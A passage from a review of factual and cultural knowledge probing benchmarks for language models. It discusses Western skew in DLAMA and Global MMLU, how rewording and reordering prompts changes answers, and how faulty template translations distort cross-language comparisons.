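5. If desired, accept broader answers. "English" then counts where Wikidata has "American English", and "New York City" counts for someone whose recorded birthplace is a hospital there.

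The last step raised the overall score of arBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, from 22.6% to 27.7%. It also makes birthplace questions easier, because naming only the country counts as correct.

Keleg and Magdy used 20 relations and took up to 1,000 triples per relation for each group of countries. They compared facts about Western countries with facts about the 22 members of the Arab League, 13 countries in East and Southeast Asia, and 12 in South America. The three comparisons contain 78,259 triples in total.

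### Results on contrasting sets of facts

The table gives P@1 for each side of the three comparisons. KyKim is a Korean version of BERT and BETO a Spanish one.

| Comparison | Prompt language | Model | Non-Western facts | Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab–West | Arabic | mBERT | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Arab–West | Arabic | arBERT | 33.6% | 23.0% |
| Arab–West | English | mBERT | 21.2% | 37.7% |
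| Arab–West | English | English BERT | 27.5% | 31.3% |
| Asia–West | Korean | mBERT | 16.4% | 28.5% |
| Asia–West | Korean | KyKim | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Asia–West | English | mBERT | 33.0% | 39.9% |
| Asia–West | English | English BERT | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| South America–West | Spanish | mBERT | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| South America–West | Spanish | BETO | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| South America–West | English | mBERT | 27.0% | 37.6% |
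| South America–West | English | English BERT | 26.9% | 31.3% |

In the Arab–West comparison, arBERT did better on Arab facts and English BERT on Western ones. These averages are not quite fair, because the Western side has more questions from some very hard relations, such as record labels, with 1,000 Western facts and 166 Arab ones. The pattern holds on the ten relations that have 1,000 facts on each side, where arBERT averages 35.6% for Arab facts and 28.0% for Western ones, while English BERT averages 28.9% and 38.9%. English BERT's advantage on Western facts is therefore larger than the published averages suggest.

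The other comparisons are less regular. BETO did better on Western facts, which include facts about Spain, than on South American ones. English BERT did better on Asian facts than on Western ones, mainly because of one relation, the country of origin of a film or other work. It very often predicted "Japan" for this relation, and so scored 79.7% on the Asian facts and 4.3% on the Western ones. Without that relation, it would score about 35% on Asian facts and 34% on Western ones.

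The new facts also affect how to interpret mLAMA's comparison of languages. English was still mBERT's best language, even for questions about Arab countries, so the Western skew did not create its advantage. However, mBERT's Arabic score was 65% of its English score on Arab facts and only 40% on Western ones, so a benchmark with mostly Western facts makes Arabic look worse than one with mostly Arab facts. For Korean, the figure was lower on Asian facts (50%) than on Western ones (71%). Most of the Asian facts are not about Korea, which may be why they gave Korean no advantage.

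The contrast also helps in working out why a model favours certain answers. Keleg and Magdy note that predicting Italy in Italian is not a bias if Italy is usually the right answer in the Italian data. Kassner and colleagues used the same triples in all four languages for that comparison, so different facts can't explain why the answers changed. However, their counts do not show how many answers were right.

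DLAMA makes such patterns easier to detect. When asked for the original language of a film or other work, English BERT answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab facts, and arBERT answered "Arabic" for 30.8% of the Western ones. English BERT scored 88.9% on the Western facts for this relation and 36.1% on the Arab ones, so the Western score alone would overstate its knowledge of the subject.

Some preferences do not depend on the prompt's language. English BERT's preference for Japan appeared on both sides, as did arBERT's preference for Germany and France. English BERT also answered Madrid to more than half of the South American questions about where people were born or died, probably because it could not distinguish South American names from Spanish ones. On places of death, it scored 0.5% for South Americans and 10.3% for Westerners. For some other relations, such as which country a place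 is in, even the wrong answers tended to come from the right region, which suggests that the model had learned, or guessed, roughly where the subject belonged.

Keleg and Magdy also put some of the questions to GPT-3.5. In English, it correctly named about 95% of both Arab and Western capitals. When asked in English for twin cities, it answered correctly for 33% of Western cities and 3% of Arab ones. In Arabic, it answered correctly for 6% of each group, so the Western advantage on this relation appeared only in English.

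### What a balanced set leaves out

DLAMA takes its facts from Wikidata, so it can only be as varied as Wikidata. The same query found 468 facts about twin cities in the West and 67 in the Arab countries. Requiring names in every language removes more facts, possibly the most local ones. There were too many triples for Keleg and Magdy to check by hand. They used only relations already in mLAMA, so DLAMA has balanced facts about birthplaces and record labels but none about weddings or meals.

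A set can also be balanced between regions and lopsided within one. Keleg and Magdy report the entropy of the answers to each relation, a measure of how varied they are:

entropy = −Σ p(o) × log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of questions with the answer o. If all the answers are the same, the entropy is 0, as it is for the official languages of the Arab countries. For 19 countries with 19 different capitals, it is 4.2. It is 0.5 for the country of origin of Asian works, where Japan is the answer to roughly nine questions in ten. Half of the facts in this relation are about Asian works, but very few concern Thailand or Vietnam.

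### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

DLAMA uses the members of the Arab League to represent "Arab cultures", which its creators acknowledge is a simplification. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) describes grouping people by country as the norm in the field. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. In a hand-picked sample of benchmarks, they judged that six, including BLEnD and X-FACTR, treat nations as cultures. They argue that borders are products of politics and colonial history, and that a single national answer hides differences of religion, language and ethnicity. They would keep the nation as a category alongside others, such as local and diaspora communities.

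The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. A country is the right unit for a question about its capital, and most of X-FACTR's facts are encyclopedic ones like this. It is a much worse unit for a question about the color of wedding dresses in India. GeoMLAMA accepts only "red" as the answer, though a Christian bride may wear white and a Hindu bride red.

Dataset makers rely more on coarse stand-ins for culture than on established frameworks from social science, according to *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 378 papers on culture and language technology. Replacing countries with languages does not solve the problem, because speakers of one language can live very differently. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics of web pages from different countries in the same language. On its scale, Arabic pages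 from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, while random halves of a single country's pages were usually less than 0.002 apart. The sorting into topics was unreliable, but the gap between Egypt and Morocco is far larger than sampling error alone would produce.

### Which places newer benchmarks cover

The Western skew extends beyond fill-in-the-blank tests to MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions that has been translated into many languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 of its questions, 28% of which they judged to require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% concerned the United States.

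Singh and colleagues found that model rankings changed more often on these culturally specific questions than on the rest. They attribute this to culture, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject. More than half of the culturally specific questions come from the humanities, compared with 10% of the others, and only 3% come from science and mathematics, compared with 45% of the others. Some of the ranking changes may therefore reflect which models are better at subjects such as history or physics.

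Geographic coverage is still uneven. In *ListQA* (2026), a test in which the answers are lists of facts, 78% of the items concern North America. The models did worst on items about Africa and Asia, but there are too few of these to affect the overall score much.

Benchmarks made specifically to test cultural knowledge cover more of the world but still have gaps. Al Ghussin and colleagues catalogued 277 of them by region and by 14 categories of culture, such as values, knowledge and social context. Of the 266 combinations of category and region, 56 had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 of the 14 categories, Central America for 10, Central Asia for seven and Middle Africa for six. Every combination had at least 50 web pages in the collection they studied, so a shortage of text is not the reason for the gaps, although 50 pages is not many.

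These figures probably overstate coverage, because one small benchmark is enough to count as coverage. Coverage is worse at the finer scale of language-country pairs. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 863 pairs that no benchmark with a defined region covers, including Bosnian in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for which they had three million web pages.

Some recent benchmarks reverse the usual skew. *CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 items on 53 countries and regions, of which 39% concern Asia and 7% the Americas. Its item counts still do not follow population, with 312 items on New Zealand, 262 on Timor-Leste and 74 on China. Coverage can also depend on what models can do. *MAKIEval* (2025), which checks the cultural references in model-written text, leaves out native African languages because open models produced very poor text in the two tested.

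Counting questions by country can mislead, because many questions about a country may cover only one kind of fact. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. They found 362 questions (8.4%) about the Global South, and 128 of these concerned Colombia. But 117 of the Colombian questions asked when a municipality was founded, and all 117 came from one contributor. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%. Zahra and colleagues also scored the questions for cultural bias, but their raters often disagreed, so the counts are the more reliable part of the audit.

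## Experiments that reword the template

A benchmark that uses only one template for each fact can give a misleading score, even if the facts are well chosen. To measure the effect of wording, researchers reword the sentence while keeping the fact and the language the same. The resulting change in a model's answer or score is called template sensitivity.

### Searching for better prompts

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for prompts that would get more correct answers from BERT than LAMA's hand-written templates did. They took Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words that connect them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in [Y]". They also machine-translated templates into German and back, which can turn "[X] shares a border with [Y]" into "[X] adjoins [Y]".

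Each method gave up to 40 prompts per relation. Jiang and colleagues ranked the prompts on a separate set of facts, so that they weren't choosing them on the test questions. They also combined prompts by giving each one a weight:

score(y) = w₁ × log p(y | x, t₁) + w₂ × log p(y | x, t₂) + …

Here x is the subject, y is a possible answer, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the prompts. The weights add up to 1 and also come from the separate facts.

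The table shows the results on LAMA's T-REx questions as percentages. In the "equal weight" columns, each distinct answer counts the same no matter how many questions it answers, so always giving the most common answer results in a very low score.

| Prompts | BERT-base, P@1 | BERT-base, equal weight | BERT-large, P@1 | BERT-large, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 22.0 | 2.2 | 22.0 | 2.2 |
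| LAMA's template | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 25.7 |
| Best single prompt per relation | 34.1 | 22.8 | 39.4 | 28.1 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 26.6 | 43.9 | 30.7 |
| Right with at least one prompt | 52.6 | 38.0 | 56.1 | 42.2 |

Better prompts raised the scores, but the gains were smaller when each distinct answer had equal weight. For BERT-base, the best single prompts added 3 points to P@1 but did not raise the equal-weight score, so the extra correct answers were mostly common ones.

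Some small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "plays in [Y] position" with "plays at [Y] position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points, and replacing "was created in" with "was made in" raised accuracy on another by 10.8. The largest gain was on religion, where "[X] who converted to [Y]" scored 60 points higher than LAMA's template. LAMA's template suits "Muslim" better than the gold answer "Islam". The new prompt is untrue of anyone born into their religion, so a prompt can score well without expressing the fact being tested.

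*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) took this further by dropping the requirement that a prompt make sense. It put five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, the same ones for every fact in a relation. The search for these tokens starts with mask symbols in their positions. At each step, it estimates which replacements for one token would most increase the probability of the correct answers in a training set, tries the most promising ones, and keeps the best.

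For the position an athlete plays, the search produced "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]". Such prompts raised BERT-base's P@1 to 43.3%. They helped most where the hand-written template was vague, and much less where it was clear, as with "was born in". *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) later analysed such machine-made prompts for six models. The last token usually had a strong effect, while the others were replaceable filler or keywords loosely related to the output. "Striker" and "baseman" probably help by indicating that the answer should be a sporting position. Shin and colleagues excluded the correct answers from the prompts, but a prompt trained on facts can still encode which answers are common.

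### ParaRel and consistency

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Their benchmark, ParaRel, has 328 wordings for 38 of LAMA's relations. Experts checked all the wordings, and graduate students judged 95.5% of a sample to have the same meaning as LAMA's original, so few of the differences in answers should come from bad paraphrases.

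Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer:

consistency = (pairs with matching answers) ÷ (all pairs)

A fact with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three wordings give three pairs. The table shows the measure for five of the paper's published examples from BERT-large.

| Question | Gold answer | Answers to three wordings | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 |
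| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |

Consistency here is 7 ÷ 15, or 47%. With only the first wording, BERT gets three of the five questions right, an accuracy of 60%. It gets only the Cardiff question right with all three wordings, an accuracy of 20%. It gives the same wrong answer to the Microsoft question with every wording.

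The full results, which cover 31 relations and use candidate lists, show the same divergence. The last column gives the share of facts that a model got right with every wording.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |

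BERT-large's ordinary accuracy is more than twice that of a system that ignores the subject. When a model has to answer correctly with every wording, BERT-large's lead falls to about 6 points, and both RoBERTa models do worse than that system. This requirement is strict, and it becomes stricter with more wordings. ParaRel has between 2 and 20 wordings per relation, so the last column is a poor way to compare relations.

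Consistency also varied by subject. BERT-large gave matching answers for 92% of pairs about capitals but only 44% of pairs about ownership. A geography test limited to capitals would therefore make a model look much more consistent than it is on other facts.

Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base further on three relations to make its answers agree. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training that accompanied this, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. Higher consistency is therefore a sign of more knowledge only if accuracy doesn't fall.

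### Sensitivity in newer models

Researchers now mostly test newer models with multiple-choice questions, where shuffling the options is an easy way to change the prompt without changing its meaning. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) shuffled the options in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% in every order, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but its answer changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answers changed on only 31%. A model's accuracy can therefore stay stable while many of its answers change, because the questions it gets wrong in one version are balanced by others it gets right.

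Ganesh and colleagues use this to distinguish errors that a model repeats from errors that vary with the prompt. The distinction would be useful for cultural benchmarks. A model that names the same famous dish as the usual breakfast in West Java, no matter how the question is worded, has probably learned a stereotype, while one that names a different dish each time is more likely to be guessing.

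Even tests of whether a model knows an answer are sensitive to the prompt. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examined six methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, such as checking the probability of its answer, asking how confident it is, or adding "none of the above" to the options. It tested them on Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

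Shuffling the answer options changed the probability method's verdict on a quarter of the questions for Mistral. Of the questions it classed as unknown before or after the shuffle, it classed only 28% as unknown both times. Extra spaces and typing errors also changed verdicts, though usually fewer. The methods were not reliably more stable with larger models. The usual overall score for these methods hardly changed, just as accuracy hardly changed in the medical test.

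One of the methods asks the model whether it needs more information. When Zhao and colleagues put a solved example before the question, the method classed an almost entirely different set of questions as unknown to Mistral. They suggest that the model copied the "No" in the example. Examples can make a question clearer, as they did for LAMA, but the model may also copy their answers.

The largest swings come from a test of how often a model favours a capital it has memorised over a false one in the prompt, rather than a test of recall. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same capital. The researchers tested 31 models with five wordings of the question, including "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

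For GPT-2 models, the gap between the best and worst wording was 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points. It reached 89.8 points for Pythia, a family of open models, and 95.0 for Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 favoured the memorised capital 0% of the time with the "Q:" wording, 71% with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when "Of course" came first.

Without the false statement, all the models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name most capitals, so this result doesn't mean that Qwen3 forgets capitals when the wording changes. The wording affected whether the models relied on memory or on the text in the prompt. "Of course" may suggest that the writer is returning to common knowledge. If so, the five wordings differ in meaning, and a large swing could partly reflect sensitivity to that difference. Fouilhé and colleagues also gave chat models plain text without the usual chat formatting,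 so the figures may not apply to normal conversations.

### Rewording and reordering cultural questions

*MCEval* (2025) reworded questions about a range of cultures. When DeepSeek-V3 answered in each culture's own language, rewording produced an average gap of −22.7% on questions about cultural knowledge and −17.0% on questions about cultural bias. *MCEval* suggests that the knowledge questions are more nuanced, which makes errors after rewording more likely. That nuance also makes them harder to paraphrase. For example, removing "traditional" from the question about Chinese wedding dresses could change the right answer, since many brides in China now wear white. Some of a drop like this may therefore come from changes in the questions' meaning.

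*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models that process speech on a short version of Global MMLU. Their answers to culturally sensitive questions were less stable than their answers to other questions, and the difference was largest when the order of the options changed. The speaker's accent and gender mattered much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.5 to 6.75 points higher with the options in their original order than in reverse order for every language and accent tested.

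*ABCD* (2026) reports a similar advantage for the original order on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with ten options per question, and attributes it to reliance on position. The advantage could also arise because the training data included the published questions and the models partly memorized them in that order.

Some cultural tests are much less sensitive to the order of the options. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between responses that represented ten groups of cultures. The position of a response had a negligible effect on how often models chose it (less than 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). *DiSCo* (2026) also found stable results when it rotated the options through four orders. Both studies measure which culture's response a model prefers, so their results may not carry over to questions with a right answer.

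Rewording a prompt can change individual answers without changing the broad findings. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of what people in 90 societies consider appropriate with survey results. The models underestimated the differences between societies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. However, when the prompt asked about students, who made up most of the survey's participants, GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.73 across societies with its original estimates. Some change is reasonable because that prompt asks about a different group, but the difference shows how much a small choice by the tester can affect the figures for particular countries.

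### Hidden knowledge or a memorised phrase?

A model that answers correctly with one wording and wrongly with another may have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it when the prompt is poorly worded. Or it may have learned only a link between certain words, which works when the prompt contains them. Safavi and Koutra describe this as an open disagreement, with some researchers stressing how much the right prompts can extract and others stressing how easily the answers change.

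The first explanation is convincing when a template is unclear. Adolphs and colleagues give the example "Who does Neuer play for?", which has two correct answers because the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer has played for both Bayern Munich and Germany. Adding "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" shows that the question is about national teams. With ten examples, BERT-large scored slightly higher than with the weighted combination of Jiang and colleagues (44.8% against 43.9%), and the relation that improved most was again religion. Two different methods helped with the same badly written template, so the template was probably at fault.

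Better prompts may help largely by indicating what type of answer is wanted. In the ParaRel study, BERT-base scored 45.8% with LAMA's original templates and a list of candidate answers, slightly above its 43.3% with AutoPrompt and no list. This suggests that a list provides much of the same benefit as an optimised prompt, though the comparison is loose because the 45.8% excludes many-to-many relations, which are hard for BERT.

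An unclear template can't explain the answers about Adriaan Pauw, because the list contained only places and all three sentences were about where Pauw came from. BERT probably had no firm link between Pauw and Amsterdam. It may have produced a Dutch city because the name sounded Dutch and the sentence was familiar, and produced different answers when the sentence was less familiar. Elazar and colleagues also found that BERT's internal representations of such questions grouped mainly by wording rather than by subject. This is only weak evidence that BERT's knowledge is tied to phrases, because the grouping did not predict which relations had consistent answers.

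A tester can often tell whether bad wording or fragile knowledge caused a failure by checking which countries the wording fails for. If it fails for nearly every country, the wording is probably bad. If it works for most countries but fails for Kenya, and another wording works for Kenya, the model's knowledge of Kenya is probably fragile. The cause makes little difference to someone using a chatbot, since either problem can produce a wrong answer.

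Consistent answers don't prove knowledge either. A model that merely associates "Chinese" with "red" could give the same answer to any rewording of the wedding question that keeps the word "Chinese" and asks for a colour.

### Averaging, choosing the best wording and reporting the spread

The simplest remedy is to average accuracy over several wordings, as GeoMLAMA does with its five versions of each question. The score then depends less on any one wording, but a model that gets the same 40% of the facts right in every wording scores the same as one that gets every fact right in only 40% of the wordings.

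*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythological knowledge in 18 open models, asks each question in five wordings and combines the answers, counting the question as correct if the model gives the right name for at least three. This majority vote exaggerates differences between models. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it would pass 68% of the questions, while a model with a 40% chance would pass 32%.

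Averaging probabilities across more prompts can also lower accuracy by including bad ones. For BERT-large, Jiang and colleagues got 39.4% accuracy with the best prompt alone, 40.6% when averaging the top three, and 38.4% when averaging the top five.

If the tester uses the test questions to choose a model's best wording, the score will be too high because of luck, although taking the best wording seems fair when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% with each of five wordings, and the test has 25 questions about a country, as GeoMLAMA does. If the five scores were independent, the highest would be about 11 points too high on average. In practice the error would be smaller because the wordings share the same questions.

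The solution is to choose the wording using facts that aren't in the test. LAMA's relations come from databases with plenty of spare facts, but a benchmark with only 25 questions about Kenya has none to set aside. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models can write different versions of a prompt but can't tell which will work best, so a model can't be relied on to choose the wording itself. The choice of wording also affects comparisons between models. ERNIE, a version of BERT with added information about named people and places, was 1 point ahead of BERT-base with LAMA's templates and 4.2 points ahead with the best weighted combinations of prompts.

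Shuffling the options and averaging the results reduces the effect of option order but doesn't make individual answers stable. *GYROval* (2026) reviews other remedies and finds problems with each. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias. Removing the option letters A to D lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Correcting for a model's preferred letter requires probabilities that commercial services rarely provide. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) also found that a method can make answers less sensitive to order without making them more accurate, so testers have to measure both.

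The range of scores across wordings is worth reporting, but it can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical questions, Llama 2's scores barely moved while most of its answers changed. A benchmark that already has several wordings can also report the share of matching pairs, using the answers already collected. For cultural questions, it should report this share separately for each country, since a model's answers may be consistent for the United States but not for Iran.

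## Experiments that change the language of the question

Cultural benchmarks often include the same questions in several languages, and models do better in some than in others. A model may score lower in Czech than in English because it learned the facts only from English text, because it reads Czech less well, or because the Czech sentence is faulty. mLAMA translated the templates and the names separately and then joined them automatically, which produced many faulty sentences.

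### Why one template cannot serve every language

English is an easy language for templates. "[X] was born in [Y]" works for almost any person and place because the verb and the names never change form. In Russian, "was born" is "rodilsya" for a man and "rodilas" for a woman. mLAMA has only the masculine form, so its sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya has the wrong verb form. In Czech, place names change too. Prague is "Praha", but "in Prague" is "v Praze", so a template that inserts the dictionary form produces an ungrammatical sentence. In French, the preposition depends on the country.

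Word order causes a different problem. In Turkish, Hindi and Japanese, the verb normally comes last, after the blank. A masked model can still use the verb, but a left-to-right model has to fill the blank before reaching it, with Leo Tolstoy's name but nothing to indicate whether the sentence is about where he was born, worked or died. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) avoid this by turning the template into a question followed by "The answer is:", which puts the answer last in all 17 of their languages. They also check the whole answer instead of its first token. The Chinese names for South America and Antarctica begin with the same character, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, placed an Antarctic mountain in South America. Checking only the first token would have marked this as correct.

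Cultural templates are less prone to these errors because they contain few names. In GeoMLAMA, usually only the country changes, and Yin and colleagues had annotators check every translated prompt.

### How X-FACTR inflects its templates

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, built the grammar into the templates. Their benchmark covers 23 languages, from French and Chinese to Yoruba and Ilokano. In simplified form, the Russian template for birthplaces is:

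[X, subject case] [rodilsya if X is masculine | rodilas if feminine | rodilos if neuter] v [Y, location case]

The software looks up a person's gender in Wikidata. For other names, it uses rules based on native speakers' advice, such as guessing the gender of a Greek or French word from its ending. A separate program then produces the right form of each word. The model's answer must also have the right ending.

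Native speakers of five languages checked ten sentences per template. They judged 98% of the Spanish sentences correct, 91% of the Yoruba, 87% of the Greek, and 82% of the Marathi and Russian. Even a system designed for the purpose got nearly one in five Marathi and Russian sentences wrong. The program that inflects words was weaker in Marathi because it had little Marathi training data.

The three multilingual masked models that Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues tested scored below 15% in every language, and below 5% in some. The models had no list of candidate answers and had to predict how many tokens the answer needed, which helps explain the low scores. Wrong grammatical endings contributed little. In a sample of multilingual BERT's answers, fewer than 1% of the Greek answers were the right name in the wrong form. About a quarter repeated all or part of the subject.

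Half of the facts that multilingual BERT got right in at least one language were ones it got right in only one. It answered "QQ" when asked in English who develops Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging service, but correctly answered "Tencent" when asked in Chinese. The figure of one half exaggerates the problem, because many facts had no translation in the smaller languages. The benchmark has about 45,700 facts in English and about 4,100 in Ilokano. But *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they also fail to carry facts from one language to another.

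### Does correcting the sentences raise scores?

Early evidence suggested that correcting templates makes little difference to scores. When native speakers corrected mLAMA's machine-translated templates, multilingual BERT's score rose from 18.1% to 19.4% in German and from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi, and stayed at 0.4% in Japanese. Kassner and colleagues also compared their own templates with X-FACTR's inflected ones in 14 languages, this time with a candidate list, and their simpler templates scored slightly higher, at 24% against 23%.

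In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich reached a different conclusion with Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model. They filled mLAMA's English templates with English names and translated the finished sentences with Google Translate. For four Slavic languages, they also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) translate them, using Wikidata's names but changing their endings where necessary. The model then ranked the right answer against up to 50 wrong ones. The table shows how often it ranked the right answer first.

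| Language | mLAMA template | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | – |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | – |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | – |

Each language has its own set of facts, so scores can only be compared within a row. Google's sentences raised the score in seven of the nine languages, including by 24 points in Indonesian, but made no real difference in Spanish or Croatian. The size of the gain had no clear relation to the amount of text in that language in Llama 2's training data.

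### The Czech word for "capital"

One of the largest errors was a mistranslated word. mLAMA's Czech templates translate "capital" as "kapitál", which means money, instead of "hlavní město", which means a capital city. On the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]", Llama 2 chose the right city for 52% of the questions with mLAMA's translation and 89% with Google's, which uses the correct term.

The reverse template, "[X] is the capital of [Y]", has the same mistake, but here the score rose only from 79% to 83%. Once the sentence named the city, the model could usually find the right country even though the sentence made no sense. Surface statistics explain this, since the city and the country often occur together in text and a list of possible countries narrows the choice.

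The template scores alone would also have made Llama 2 look much better at getting from a city to its country than from a country to its capital. Semenov and Sennrich show that this gap came almost entirely from the translation, rather than from the kind of asymmetry that researchers have found in language models and call the "reversal curse".

Based on the published question counts, the two templates with this mistake account for about half of the overall Czech gain of 9.1 points if every question has equal weight, and about 30% if every relation does. Wrong vocabulary was also the main problem in Vietnamese and Indonesian, where words change form much less than in Czech.

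### What may reconcile the two studies

The German result looks small partly because the native speaker corrected only six templates. If the average score covers all 44 of mLAMA's relations, a rise of 1.3 points means that the six corrected relations gained about 9 or 10 points on average, which is close to the average gain in Czech. In Japanese, the speaker corrected 14 templates, but a model that gets 0.4% right has little chance of showing an improvement. These tests had no candidate list, so the model could fail for many reasons besides grammar. The native speakers also corrected templates rather than finished sentences, so they couldn't fix endings that depend on the name.

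X-FACTR's templates do fix those endings, so something else must explain why they didn't beat mLAMA's. It may be the candidate list. If every candidate is in the dictionary form, a grammatical error makes them all less probable and may leave their ranking unchanged. The type of model could matter too, since a masked model can use words on both sides of the blank while Llama 2 has to continue the sentence. Neither study tested both types of model on the same sentences, so this is a guess.

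Some of the gain from Google Translate probably comes from its handling of names rather than from better language. Google sometimes added a clarification, for instance that a name belongs to a film, which makes the question easier because Llama 2 might otherwise take "The Pianist" for a person. In Chinese, most of the gain came from keeping a name in Latin letters or giving it in both scripts. The gains from ChatGPT, which had to keep to the Wikidata names, were much smaller, at 3.3 points in Russian, 3.6 in Czech and 0.4 in Ukrainian, with a loss of 5.4 in Croatian.

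The scoring method may also have helped. Semenov and Sennrich accepted the right answer in either its dictionary form or its inflected form, and Llama 2 strongly preferred the inflected one. If the wrong candidates were available only in the dictionary form, the right answer could be chosen just because it fitted the sentence grammatically.

The cleanest test of grammar uses only women's places of birth and death, for which mLAMA's verb is always wrong in the Slavic languages. ChatGPT used the feminine verb in at least 93% of these sentences. With them, Llama 2's score rose from 37% to 45% in Russian, from 38% to 47% in Czech and from 31% to 36% in Ukrainian, but fell from 55% to 48% in Croatian. The samples are small, and the published percentages for Croatian fit a sample of only 33 women, in which the fall would amount to two answers. With Google's sentences, the score rose 22 points in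 Czech and fell 6 in Ukrainian, although most of the verbs were correct in both languages. Correct grammar therefore seems to help a little, but a wrong word can ruin the results for a whole relation, so anyone who compares languages with machine-translated templates should check the vocabulary first.

### Separating language skill from knowledge

Even if the sentences were perfect, a low score in, say, Telugu could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or just that it reads Telugu poorly. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) adds a control to try to separate the two. It tests 79 models in 13 languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions, each in both English and the local language. The culture-specific questions come from local exams and similar sources, and native speakers confirmed that they require local knowledge. The culture-neutral questions are the 2,058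 in Global MMLU that its annotators labelled as such. If a model does worse in Telugu than in English on the neutral questions, the reason is presumably that it reads Telugu less well.

Some questions are harder than others, so the researchers do not compare percentages directly. They use a model from educational testing:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are 0 at 50% and about 0.85 at 70%. Each model gets a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, while a question keeps the same difficulty when someone translates it. This gives three measures:

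GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on neutral questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on cultural questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

Suppose a model gets 70% of the neutral questions and 60% of the cultural ones right in English. With the average gaps for Telugu and Nepali, it would get 41% of the neutral questions and 53% of the cultural ones right in the local language. It would do better in English on both sets, but switching to the local language would lower its score by 29 points on the neutral questions and only 7 on the cultural ones. Zhang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the local language gives better access to cultural knowledge, and that poor language skills "mask" this advantage.

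The table shows the average gaps, with the languages grouped by how much digital text and data they have. The last row is calculated from the others.

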